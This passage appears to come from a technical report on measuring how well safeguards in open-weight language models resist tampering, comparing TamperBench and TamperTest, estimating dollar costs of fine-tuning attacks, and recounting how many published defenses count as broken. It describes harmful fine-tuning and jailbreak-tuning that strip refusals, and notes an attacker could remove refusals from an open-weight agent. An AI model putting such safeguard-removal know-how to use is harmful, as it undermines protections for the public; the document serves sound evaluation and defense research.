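The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is more informative than a label of broken or unbroken, but the amount of training in a step varies, so 500 steps in one paper can involve more training than 5,000 in another. To make results comparable, researchers can convert steps into computing or money, or score how a model behaves under attack. Two frameworks from 2026, TamperBench and TamperTest, use the second approach.

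### From steps to dollars

The computing in a fine-tuning run is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × steps × examples per step × tokens per example

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The product of the last three factors is the total number of tokens.

In the 10,000-step attack on the Deep Ignorance models, each step covered 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 32,768 tokens. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the strong-filter model in February 2026, they used 126 steps of six multiple-choice questions each, which is about 600 tokens per step if a question is about 100 tokens long. The step counts differ by a factor of about 80, but the token counts would differ by about 4,000.

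The longer attack used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (305 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

The model's original training used 550 billion tokens, so the attack took about 0.055 percent as much computing. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^19 operations is rough because the number of operations per parameter per token depends on the training method. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 in their original training runs, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Two of their four attack runs used LoRA, which should need fewer than six.

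The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. The cloud provider CoreWeave charges $50.44 an hour for a machine with eight H200s, or $6.31 per processor, so the attack would cost $214 there. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists an hourly rate of $4.59 per processor, or $156 for the attack. It lists rates of $10.00 to $10.60 for the largest cloud companies, or $340 to $360 for the attack. Spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice, would lower the cost to $89 at CoreWeave and $78 at Jarvislabs.

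These figures assume that the attacker pays only for the processors in use. Someone who rented CoreWeave's whole machine for 17 hours and left six processors idle would pay $857. O'Brien and colleagues write that "these attacks" took 17 hours, which could mean each run or all four together. If it means all four, one run would cost a quarter as much.

Casper and colleagues write that attacks lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At the speed of the Deep Ignorance test, 1,000 steps would take nearly two hours on two processors and cost about $16 at Jarvislabs' standard rate. The dollar estimate looks about right for a few thousand steps, but finishing in minutes would require shorter examples, a smaller model or more processors.

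Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, ran attacks of 500 steps, with eight examples of up to 2,048 tokens per step. The table compares one such attack on an 8-billion-parameter model to the longer attack.

| Measure | 10,000-step attack | 500-step attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Examples, including repeats | 160,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Tokens | 305 million | At most 8.2 million | 37 |
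| Operations | 1.3 × 10^19 | 3.9 × 10^17 | 32 |
| Hours on one H200 | 34 | About 1.1 | 32 |
| Cost at $4.59 an hour | $156 | About $5 | 32 |

The last two rows for the shorter attack assume it runs at the same speed on the same hardware, although Dahlgren and Muhamed used older A100 processors. Anyone comparing only step counts would underestimate the difference between the tests.

Compute is a better unit than steps, but it doesn't account for what the attacker trains on. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text would take as much compute as fine-tuning on the same amount of text from biology papers, but the encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as measures of an attack, and say that existing toolkits have no settled way to handle them.

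### TamperBench and the worst of 40 trials

TamperBench measures how harmful a model becomes after the best attack the benchmark's designers can find. Hossain and colleagues used it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published safeguards, including TAR and circuit breaking. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tune the model on harmful examples and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

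For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose the next settings. It varied the learning rate, the learning-rate schedule, the format of the examples and the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024). The search avoids the weakness of testing at a single learning rate. The program did not search settings for the ninth attack because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run.

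An automated judge scored the model's responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Hossain and colleagues then discarded any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10 percent of its starting value, and reported the most harmful trial that remained. The main results use no other cutoff, so there is no harm score at which a model counts as broken.

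Without the limit, the search can favor attacks that badly damage the model's general abilities. In the most harmful trial of one attack on Qwen3-8B, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent. The search optimized only for harm, and the team applied the limit afterwards. A search that applied the limit from the start might have found more harmful attacks that stayed within it.

The limit is also hard to apply to a model that was already damaged. The published TAR model scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the same model without TAR. Ten percent of 18 is 1.8 points, or about ten of the 560 questions. The sampling error at that score is about 1.6 points, so whether a trial counts could depend on luck.

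All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples worded like jailbreaks, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Scores were about as high in smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

These scores need to be read alongside each model's score before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct finished at 0.90, among the highest, but it started at 0.64, so much of its final score reflects weak safety training at release.

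A table that listed all 21 models as broken would also hide differences between them. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, and after the malicious attacks its model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the unprotected model. TAR therefore gives some protection, but the damage to the model's general ability is a serious drawback.

Another result shows more clearly how a label can hide differences in a defense's effect. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, which trains a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, against a weaker attack. The attack ran for at most 64 steps with batches of 16, and only 2 percent of its data was harmful, or about 20 examples. After the team tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of the base version of Llama-3-8B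 only from 0.56 to 0.41.

The full-strength attack raised the score to at least 0.82 with every version of Booster, so a label based on that attack would only mark Booster as broken. The scores also show that Booster protected one model almost completely against a small attack, and another model much less. The tuning makes this test favorable to Booster, although the team searched for new attack settings afterwards.

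### Claimed and observed step counts

Hossain and colleagues justify their benchmark partly on the grounds that designers claim resistance to thousands of steps, while retests found resistance to only several hundred. Much of that gap could come from a change of unit, because Casper and colleagues had measured the claimed resistance in examples, not steps.

At TamperBench's batch size of 16, a claim of 10,000 examples amounts to only 625 steps. The gap is real for TAR because its early claim was in steps. Nobody can calculate the gap for the field as a whole without knowing the batch size behind each claim.

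TamperBench's results are consistent with the lower figure, since no fine-tuning run lasted more than 1,024 steps. But the main results give the winning trial's harm score and not its length, so they don't show how quickly each attack succeeded. The winning trial was also one of 40, so an attacker who had to repeat the search would need to run all 40, while one who already knew good settings would need only one run.

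### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed wanted a score that takes account of when a safeguard fails. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Their framework, TamperTest, therefore tests the model every 100 steps during the attack. At step t it calculates a tamper resistance score:

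TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up the score over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

This is the area under the curve of safety times capability, from the start of the attack to step T. With T at 500, the area could be as large as 500, but the published values range from 0.145 to 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed presumably divided the area by T, which gives the average of safety times capability over the attack.

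Multiplying safety by capability prevents a model from earning a high score by being useless. A model that gets every question wrong has perfect safety and no capability, so its score is zero. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two measures at each stage of the attack before averaging, because otherwise a model could score well by being safe at one stage and capable at another.

Suppose two safeguards leave capability at 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. The table gives the share of WMDP-Bio questions that each model answers correctly.

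| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Safeguard B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Safeguard A has a TRS of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 at every step, so its area is 0.30 × 500 = 150. Safeguard B has a TRS of 0.45 up to step 200 and 0.15 from step 300, with a straight line between them. Its area is

(0.45 × 200) + (0.30 × 100) + (0.15 × 200) = 150

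Dividing by 500 gives both safeguards a TRI of 0.30, but they protect against different attackers. An attacker who can run only 200 steps gets nothing better than guesses from the model protected by B, while the model protected by A answers half the questions correctly from the start. An attacker who can run 300 steps does much better against B than against A. If a safeguard counts as broken once the model passes 60 percent accuracy, only B is broken.

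The tie also depends on where the test stops. If the test had ended at step 200, B would have scored 0.45 and A 0.30. If it had run to step 1,000 with no further change, B would have fallen to 0.225 and A would have stayed at 0.30.

Averaging results over the whole attack can also overstate a safeguard's resistance. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability often fell and then partly recovered. An attacker can save the weights at the most useful point and ignore what happens later, so the safeguard's worst result during the attack may matter more than the average.

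TamperTest also treats damage to general ability differently from the earlier tests. When an attack wrecked the model, Rosati and colleagues counted it as a success for the defense, and Hossain and colleagues discarded the trial. TamperTest lowers the model's score when it loses capability. This makes sense for a developer who wants users to be able to fine-tune the model safely, but it penalizes a safeguard designed to make the model useless to anyone who tampers with it.

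### What TamperTest's ranking measures

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. The models in the first two rows of scores below have no special safeguard against tampering.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added safeguard | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

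The table leaves out five other models without added safeguards, which scored between 0.194 and 0.320. Two small unprotected models scored highest partly because the TRI doesn't compare a model with its own unprotected version, so a model that never learned much biology starts with a high safety score whether or not anything protects it. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini did well because of its carefully chosen synthetic training data, but they did not test this.

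Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, beat the unprotected Llama by only 0.005, and the comparison uses two different versions of Llama. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size, the unprotected model's score fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They reasonably consider this drop small compared with the range across all models, but it would be enough to put the unprotected model below the one with circuit breaking. Each test used only 100 questions, which makes the middle of the ranking more uncertain.

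TAR came last because of its capability score, which averaged 0.144. Its safety score averaged 0.917, equivalent to answering about 8 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem on MMLU-Pro, where the TAR model left out the required letter in 22 percent of its responses. When they used a judge that accepted answers in words, its score rose from 18 to 24 percent. In TamperTest, a missing answer would raise the safety score on the biology test and lower the capability score on the others.

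### Choices that affect both scales

The choice of attacks can affect a test's result as much as the safeguard does. TamperTest averages four attacks at one learning rate, while TamperBench reports the worst result from a search. A safeguard that stops three attacks completely but fails against a fourth will have a good average despite its bad worst case. TamperBench's nine attacks still don't cover every way to change a model. They leave out pruning, which removes parts of the network, and merging the model with another one, both of which Casper and colleagues list.

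TamperBench's results also depend on the maximum budget. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the harmful training set from 64 examples to 3,000, and the highest harm scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. More trials could also raise a reported maximum, since the search keeps the most harmful result it finds within the limit on how much ability the model may lose.

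Changing the judge can change how protective a safeguard appears. Across the malicious attacks, the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini scored the answers and 0.76 with a smaller judge. The TAR model scored 0.41 with the smaller judge, and that 0.35 difference makes TAR look much more protective than the 0.12 drop in the worst score does.

A harm score can also depend on both a model's willingness to help and its ability to. After tampering, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76, while the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the small model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. WMDP-Bio measures knowledge instead, so a model that agrees to every request but knows little biology could do well in TamperTest and badly in TamperBench.

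If testers published the full curve for each attack, with tokens on the horizontal axis, readers could choose their own budget and cutoff. The results would still depend on which attacks and questions the testers chose.

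## Whether a higher cost counts as protection

Prices and scores can show that one model takes more work to attack than another, but researchers disagree about whether the extra work protects anyone. Researchers who specialize in breaking defenses tend to say it doesn't, while designers of safeguards for released weights have to hope it does, because an attacker with enough training steps and data can probably undo any safeguard.

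### The case against counting compute

Athalye and colleagues hold that a test should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing power, for example by allowing fewer than several thousand iterations. They compare a defense that takes one second to attack with one that takes ten, but they stipulate that the two are "equally robust". Robustness here seems to mean accuracy within a stated limit on distortion, regardless of time. The comparison therefore shows how they use the word, but it doesn't prove that a delay is useless to a defender.

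The case studies by Athalye and colleagues give a better reason to distrust cost as protection. The designers of randomization, which resizes and pads each picture at random, had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack on their whole system partly because of the computation it would need. Athalye and colleagues found ways to carry out both attacks with less computation. A designer's estimate of an attacker's costs covers only the attacks the designer has thought of.

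Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. They add that nobody should credit a defense with "true complexity-theoretic security", meaning security that rests on a calculation too large for anyone to finish, if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. They accept that many real systems are secure because of such calculations, and object only that 24 hours on a cluster is too little computing. At CoreWeave's rate, a day on one machine with eight H200 processors costs $1,211 and a day on eight such machines costs $9,684, either of which many small companies could afford.

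### The case for counting it

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness. Computer security has long rated systems by their work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break in, and the paper calls for a similar measure for jailbreaks. The usual success rate after ten attempts doesn't capture this difficulty, because it is 100 percent both for a chatbot that complies with a harmful request immediately and for one that first complies on the tenth attempt.

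They allowed up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and counted the operations used. The table shows how many trillion operations had been used per request, on average, by the time half the requests had succeeded.

| Model | Gradient-based attack | Prompts rewritten by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
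| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

With templates, the success rate after ten attempts was 99 percent on the small Qwen2.5 model and 94 percent on the large one, but the attack needed 2.8 times as much computing on the large model. The success rates alone don't show this difference, which supports measuring computing too. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computing on the large model, but an attacker can use the templates instead, so 2.8 is the better measure of the extra protection. By the same reasoning, the extra safety training on Qwen3 added only 16 percent to the computing needed for the least demanding attack, and it made the gradient-based attack easier.

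These amounts are all tiny. During the 10,000-step attack on the Deep Ignorance models, each H200 GPU did about 100 trillion operations a second. Generating text uses a processor less efficiently than training does, but 22.8 trillion operations would still cost far less than a cent. Measuring cost shows differences between these models, but it doesn't show that any of them would deter an attacker.

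Some of the strongest critics of weak defenses partly accept that raising an attacker's cost counts as protection. Nasr and colleagues write that filters are easy to deploy and can block some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", which makes them useful as part of a larger defense. Qi and colleagues define a safeguard as durable if changing the weights can't remove it or if removal is "significantly harder", so a high enough cost counts as success. They also grant that some defenses may raise attackers' costs on average without improving security in the worst case, although they did not study such defenses.

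### Which attackers a higher cost stops

Suppose an attack costs C₀ without a defense and C₁ with it. The defense prices out an attacker with budget B only if

C₀ ≤ B < C₁

A defense that raises the cost of an attack from C₀ to C₁ stops only attackers who can spend at least C₀ but less than C₁. Its value therefore depends on how many such attackers there are and how much harm they would do.

Raising the time per picture from one second to ten would stop almost no one who wants a single doctored picture, so Athalye and colleagues are right about that attacker. But someone who has to alter a million pictures a day would need 12 processors running around the clock at one second each, and 116 at ten seconds. If each processor costs $4.59 an hour, the daily bill rises from about $1,300 to about $12,800, which could make a spam operation unprofitable.

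Filters on a hosted service also require repeated effort, because every user has to get past them. A casual user may give up, and the operator can watch for attacks and update the filters.

With released weights, an attacker may need to succeed only once. Someone who removes a safeguard can post the altered model, and everyone else then only has to download it. Protection therefore depends on the cost to the most capable attacker willing to share, and the average cost of removing the safeguard no longer matters much. A higher cost still helps against people who have to work alone, at least until an altered copy appears.

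A defense that only raises the attacker's cost may also help when nobody is attacking. Qi and colleagues distinguish the worst case, in which a developer tries to stop every adversary, from the average case, in which an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents won't search for the learning rate that most damages the safeguard, so a safeguard that survives ordinary settings would protect the company's customers even if an expert could remove it in an hour. RepNoise would have failed even this easier test, since it lost most of its protection after training on 100 harmless examples.

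### Safes rated in minutes

Qi and colleagues offer the ratings of burglary-resistant safes as an example of a properly limited security claim. A TL-15 rating from the testing organization UL certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, a manufacturer's description of the tests, says two testers study the safe's drawings and plan for about 20 minutes. They may use picking tools, drills, hammers of up to 8 pounds and pry bars of up to 5 feet. The TL-30 test also lets them attack the door with power saws or abrasive cutting wheels. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. The safe fails if the testers defeat the lock or make a 6-square-inch opening within the time limit.

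These conditions amount to a threat model, and access to the drawings is the equivalent of a white-box attack. A burglar who gets in after 20 minutes, or who uses a power saw, has not proved the rating wrong. The rating also excludes the attacker's preparation, just as the step count of a successful fine-tuning run excludes the failed runs before it.

A safe's protection also depends on which part is attacked. UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) defines TL-15 as a test of the door and front face, and has a separate class, TL-15X6, for safes that testers also attack through the body. American Security describes an additional five-minute test of the body for TL-15. Either way, a thief who goes through the back may need less than the 15 minutes in the rating's name.

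A guide from the US Navy's Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center says that safes are rated in man-minutes, so two people working together for 15 minutes would use 30. The guide and American Security seem to disagree about the unit, much as papers on safeguards mix steps with examples. The guide also gives separate times for different attacks on government filing cabinets. A Class 5 cabinet must withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of covert entry (which an expert could detect afterwards), and 20 man-hours of entry that leaves no detectable trace. The longest of these times is 120 times the shortest, and a single figure for the cabinet would hide that difference.

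Safeguards could carry graded ratings, as home safes do. Under UL's revised standard, a first-level safe must withstand one technician with common hand tools for five minutes, and a second-level safe must withstand two technicians with more aggressive tools for ten. A safeguard's rating could name the kinds of training, the range of learning rates and the number of tokens it must withstand, and a higher level could extend all three.

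The protection doesn't carry over as well as the wording. A 15-minute delay is valuable if an alarm brings the police in ten. Some ratings account for how long the contents are at risk. According to UL, a cash machine designed for business hours gets only a five-minute attack test because someone empties it every night. Nobody can empty a released model or interrupt the person attacking it, so a short delay gives little protection.

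### A cipher break that changed nothing

Cryptographers state attack costs too, but the costs are large enough that a cipher can be broken and still protect its users. AES-128 is a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key, which allows 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Ideally, an attacker would have no faster method than trying them all. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, found one that takes 2^126.1 operations, each comparable to trying a key. The saving is

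2^128 ÷ 2^126.1 = 2^1.9 ≈ 3.7

The attack by Bogdanov and colleagues needs about 27 percent of the work of a full search, which lowers the effective strength of AES-128 from 128 bits to about 126. AES-128 is broken under a rule that counts any attack faster than trying every key as a break.

They also wrote that the attack does not threaten the practical use of AES "in any way". A machine performing 10^18 of these operations a second would need about 2.9 trillion years for the attack, compared with about 11 trillion for a full search. The attacker would also need the encrypted versions of about 2^88 (3 × 10^26) chosen messages. Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues (2014) note in *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES* that this amount of data raises doubts about whether anyone could carry out the original attack.

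A tamper-resistance safeguard could meet its claim and still stop almost no one. If it withstands every attack of up to 500 steps, it counts as unbroken under a 500-step claim, yet trying one such attack on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $5. AES-128 fails a very strict claim but remains secure, so a tally that recorded only "broken" or "unbroken" would wrongly rank the safeguard above it.

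Cipher designers can also lengthen the key. Each extra bit doubles the work of a full search and adds almost no work for the user. Designers of safeguards have no comparable method.

### Budgets from hobbyists to states

A claim of weak resistance has to specify an attack budget, and proposed budgets vary widely. One proposal assumes that a community of enthusiasts who want to unlock a popular model would have at least $1 million, and that a state or a large terrorist group would have 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training the model from scratch.

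The second figure, the cost of training from scratch, would be about $281,000 for a Deep Ignorance model. The original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the 10,000-step attack, which cost $156 at Jarvislabs' standard rate, and the estimate assumes the same speed and price. The table shows how many 10,000-step attacks that budget and two smaller ones would buy.

| Attacker | Budget | 10,000-step attacks |
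|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $200 | 1 |
| Small group | $10,000 | 64 |
| State or large terrorist group | $2,800 to $28,000 | 18 to 180 |
| Community of enthusiasts | $1 million | About 6,400 |

Setting the state's budget as a percentage of the training cost makes sense only for a model that was expensive to train. If training cost $100 million, a budget of 1% to 10% would be $1 million to $10 million. For a small model, the same percentage gives the state less money than the enthusiasts, which is absurd, so a fixed sum is more realistic. A group that could pay for the laboratory work behind a biological weapon would be unlikely to give up over a computing bill of $10,000.

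No safeguard can add more to an attacker's costs than the cost of training a model from scratch, and no test has come close to showing that a safeguard adds that much.

In practice the ceiling may be lower. The attacker may need only one subject that the original training covered, or may find another open-weight model that is nearly as good and has no safeguard. The attacker could also train a replacement on the safeguarded model's outputs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which concerns image generators, excludes this attack from its threat model because no defense in the weights can withstand it, even in principle. The attack should work less well for hazardous biology, since a model that lacks the knowledge can't pass it on in its answers.

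### Barriers that shrink after release

The safeguard in a released model stays the same while attacks get cheaper. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of an attack by k, and that cost falls by a factor of r each year, the delay is

years gained = ln k ÷ ln r

If a safeguard makes an attack ten times as expensive and the cost of attacks falls by a factor of three each year, then after ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years, attacking the safeguarded model costs what attacking an unprotected one cost on the day of release.

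The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. It estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of roughly three each year, and that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. If both trends continue and apply in full, costs fall by a factor of about 4.2 each year. The last column below shows how much breaking a safeguard would have to cost today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years.

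| Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a tenfold barrier | Delay from a hundredfold barrier | Breaking cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | About $27,000 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | $270,000 |
| 4.2 times | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | About $741,000 |

The choice of rate matters more than the precision of the formula. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of every attack, so the 1.4-fold rate is the safest to apply. The threefold rate describes training a model to a given standard, so it applies most directly to the ceiling. Fine-tuning attacks may improve faster or more slowly. Methods also improve in jumps, and a single discovery can remove most of a barrier at once. If someone finds a learning rate that breaks a safeguard in 60 steps instead of 600, a tenfold barrier disappears immediately rather than over the 2.1 years it would take at the threefold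 rate.

For models as small as the Deep Ignorance ones, the $270,000 in the table is close to the $281,000 ceiling, so even a perfect safeguard would barely keep the cost above $10,000 for three years at the threefold rate. A larger model has a higher ceiling, but that helps only if safeguards on larger models also cost more to break, and the few experiments on this conflict.

A delay can still be useful. Two years might be enough to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, or to stockpile treatments. The safeguard's value then depends on whether anyone uses the time, which no test of the model can measure.

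### When agents supply the skill

Besides computing power, an attack requires someone to choose the data, write the training code and notice when a run has failed. The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the skill needed to start an attack may be a bigger obstacle than running the training steps.

Suppose an attack takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, plus computing that costs $5 without a safeguard and $150 with one. The safeguard multiplies the computing cost by 30 but raises the total only from $2,005 to $2,150, or about 7 percent. Reporting only the number of steps in the attack would make the safeguard look far more effective against this attacker than it is.

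AI agents may be reducing the skill an attacker needs. Fine-tuning a model is ordinary engineering work, which AI companies are trying to automate. Even without an agent, the search program that Hossain and colleagues used chooses learning rates and training lengths automatically. A hosted agent might refuse to help remove a safeguard, but an attacker could remove the refusals from an open-weight agent and use that instead. It is uncertain how much an agent would help a novice, because experts ran the main tamper-resistance experiments and the results don't show where a novice would get stuck.

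If an agent reduced the engineering cost from $2,000 to $50, the total cost of an attack would fall to $55 without the safeguard and $200 with it. The safeguard would then make the attack 3.6 times as expensive, a much larger relative increase than before. But attacking the protected model would cost only about a tenth of what attacking the unprotected model used to cost.

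## Recounting the same results under different rules

The 2018, 2020 and 2025 tallies and the tests of safeguards use different definitions of a break, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Applying the same rules to all of them shows how much of each total depends on how breaks were counted. The rates below are new calculations from the teams' published figures, and some rest on assumptions that the teams might reject.

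### Four rules

- Claim rule: a defense is broken if an attack within its threat model leaves it with less protection than its designers claimed.
- Benefit rule: a defense is broken if an attack leaves the model no better protected than it would be without the defense.
- Budget rule: a defense is broken if an attacker succeeds in more than half of all attempts without exceeding a fixed budget.
- Any-success rule: a defense is broken if any attack on it has ever succeeded, on any input and at any cost.

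The "more than half" cutoff in the budget rule is arbitrary, but the rule needs one because a budget alone doesn't define how much success counts as a break. In the table below, the budget for the two safeguards (TAR and the strong filter) is 500 fine-tuning steps. For the other defenses, it is whatever the testers used.

| Case | Claim | Benefit | Budget | Any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | Broken | Not broken | Not broken (45% success) | Broken |
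| Adversarial training, 2018 | Not broken | Not broken | Broken (53%) | Broken |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not broken | Not broken | Broken (84%) | Broken |
| k-winners-take-all | Broken | Broken | Broken (100%) | Broken |
| ME-Net alone | Broken | Not broken | Broken (85%) | Broken |
| PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Broken | Not broken | Broken (71%) | Broken |
| TAR, biology questions | Broken | Not broken | Broken (66 steps) | Broken |
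| Strong filter from *Deep Ignorance* | Not broken on biology papers | Not broken | Broken (126 steps on biology questions) | Broken |

The claim and budget rules rank Defense-GAN and adversarial training in opposite order. Defense-GAN was less robust than claimed but still classified 55 percent of pictures correctly under attack, while adversarial training was as robust as claimed, at 47 percent. The budget rule therefore favors Defense-GAN, although it was tested on the easier dataset.

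Every defense in the table counts as broken under the any-success rule, and so would a model with no defense. Athalye and colleagues point out that any classifier should fail completely if the attacker can change a picture without limit. Even the two 2018 defenses with mathematical proofs would count as broken under a rule that ignores cost and distortion. The rule is useful only for checking a claim of perfect security.

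### The nine methods from 2018

The published result for 2018 was six complete breaks and one partial break among nine methods. The table shows how the break rate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only complete breaks count | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| The partial break of Defense-GAN also counts | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality wasn't a defense; only complete breaks count | 5 of 8 | 63% |
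| The same, with the partial break | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| The three omitted papers are unbroken; only complete breaks count | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| The same, with the partial break | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Cascade adversarial training's claim was too weak to matter, so it failed too; the partial break counts | 8 of 9 | 89% |

Leaving out local intrinsic dimensionality, adding the three omitted papers and counting only complete breaks gives 5 of 11, or 45 percent. The same measurements can therefore give rates from 45 to 89 percent, depending on the counting rules.

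Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Treating the two papers with proofs as unbroken is reasonable if the proofs are correct. Nobody tested the third omitted paper's claim for this tally, so calling it unbroken is a guess. Counting cascade adversarial training as a failure requires setting the minimum useful accuracy somewhere between its 16 percent and ordinary adversarial training's 47 percent, but those figures were measured under different limits on the attacker.

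"Complete" also has some give in it. Only four of the six complete breaks appear in the 2018 results table with an accuracy of 0 percent. Local intrinsic dimensionality is listed at 5 percent and PixelDefend at 9 percent. A rule requiring zero accuracy would give 4 of 9, or 44 percent. (Carlini's corrected test left stochastic activation pruning at 0.1 percent, so a very literal reader would count three.)

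### Strict and loose counts for all three sets

The loosest sensible count for 2020 and 2025 uses the claim rule and reproduces the published totals of 13 out of 13 and 12 out of 12. For 2025, Nasr and colleagues say that most of the twelve defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, so counting all twelve assumes that the rest also fell short of their original claims.

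A strict count uses the benefit rule, which needs an allowance for measurement error. One scenario out of the 80 in the 2025 tests is 1.25 percentage points, so a one-point gap between a defended and an undefended model is not meaningful. The table below shows the count under two allowances. Under the first, a defense counts as broken if its remaining advantage over the undefended model is at most ten points, and under the second, at most one point.

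| Rule | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim failed | 7 of 9 (78%) | 13 of 13 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| At most ten points of benefit left | 6 of 9 (67%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| At most one point of benefit left | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Over half of attempts succeeded within the testers' budgets | 8 of 9 (89%) | 13 of 13 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 33 of 34 (97%) |
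| Any attack succeeded | 9 of 9 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |

The benefit rows assume that an undefended classifier scores zero and that attacks on an undefended language model always succeed, except where the papers give another baseline. With the ten-point allowance, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training survive from 2020 and PIGuard from 2025. With the one-point allowance, the 2020 survivors also include EMPIR, with 1.5 percent accuracy, mixup inference, with a 1.4-point advantage, and error-correcting codes. Tramèr and colleagues report only that the accuracy of error-correcting codes fell below 5 percent, so their actual benefit might be under one point.

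Temporal dependency, the defense for speech recognition, doesn't fit this scale because its result is an amount of distortion. The defense raised the median distortion attackers needed from 41 to 46, or by 12 percent. The table lists it as broken under the ten-point allowance and unbroken under the one-point allowance. Tramèr's team considered the increase no better than that from simple measures such as rounding the audio values.

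Small changes to the allowance can also change the count. Protect AI and Model Armor each had a 90 percent attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, exactly ten points below the undefended model's 100 percent. Lowering the allowance from ten points to nine would reduce the 2025 count from 11 to 9.

Switching models has a similar effect. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defense, 56 percent with Model Armor, and 47 percent with Spotlighting, so both defenses lowered the success rate by well over ten points. Using GPT-5 Mini results wherever the paper reports them would reduce the strict 2025 count to 9 of 12 and the total for all three sets to 26 of 34, or 76 percent.

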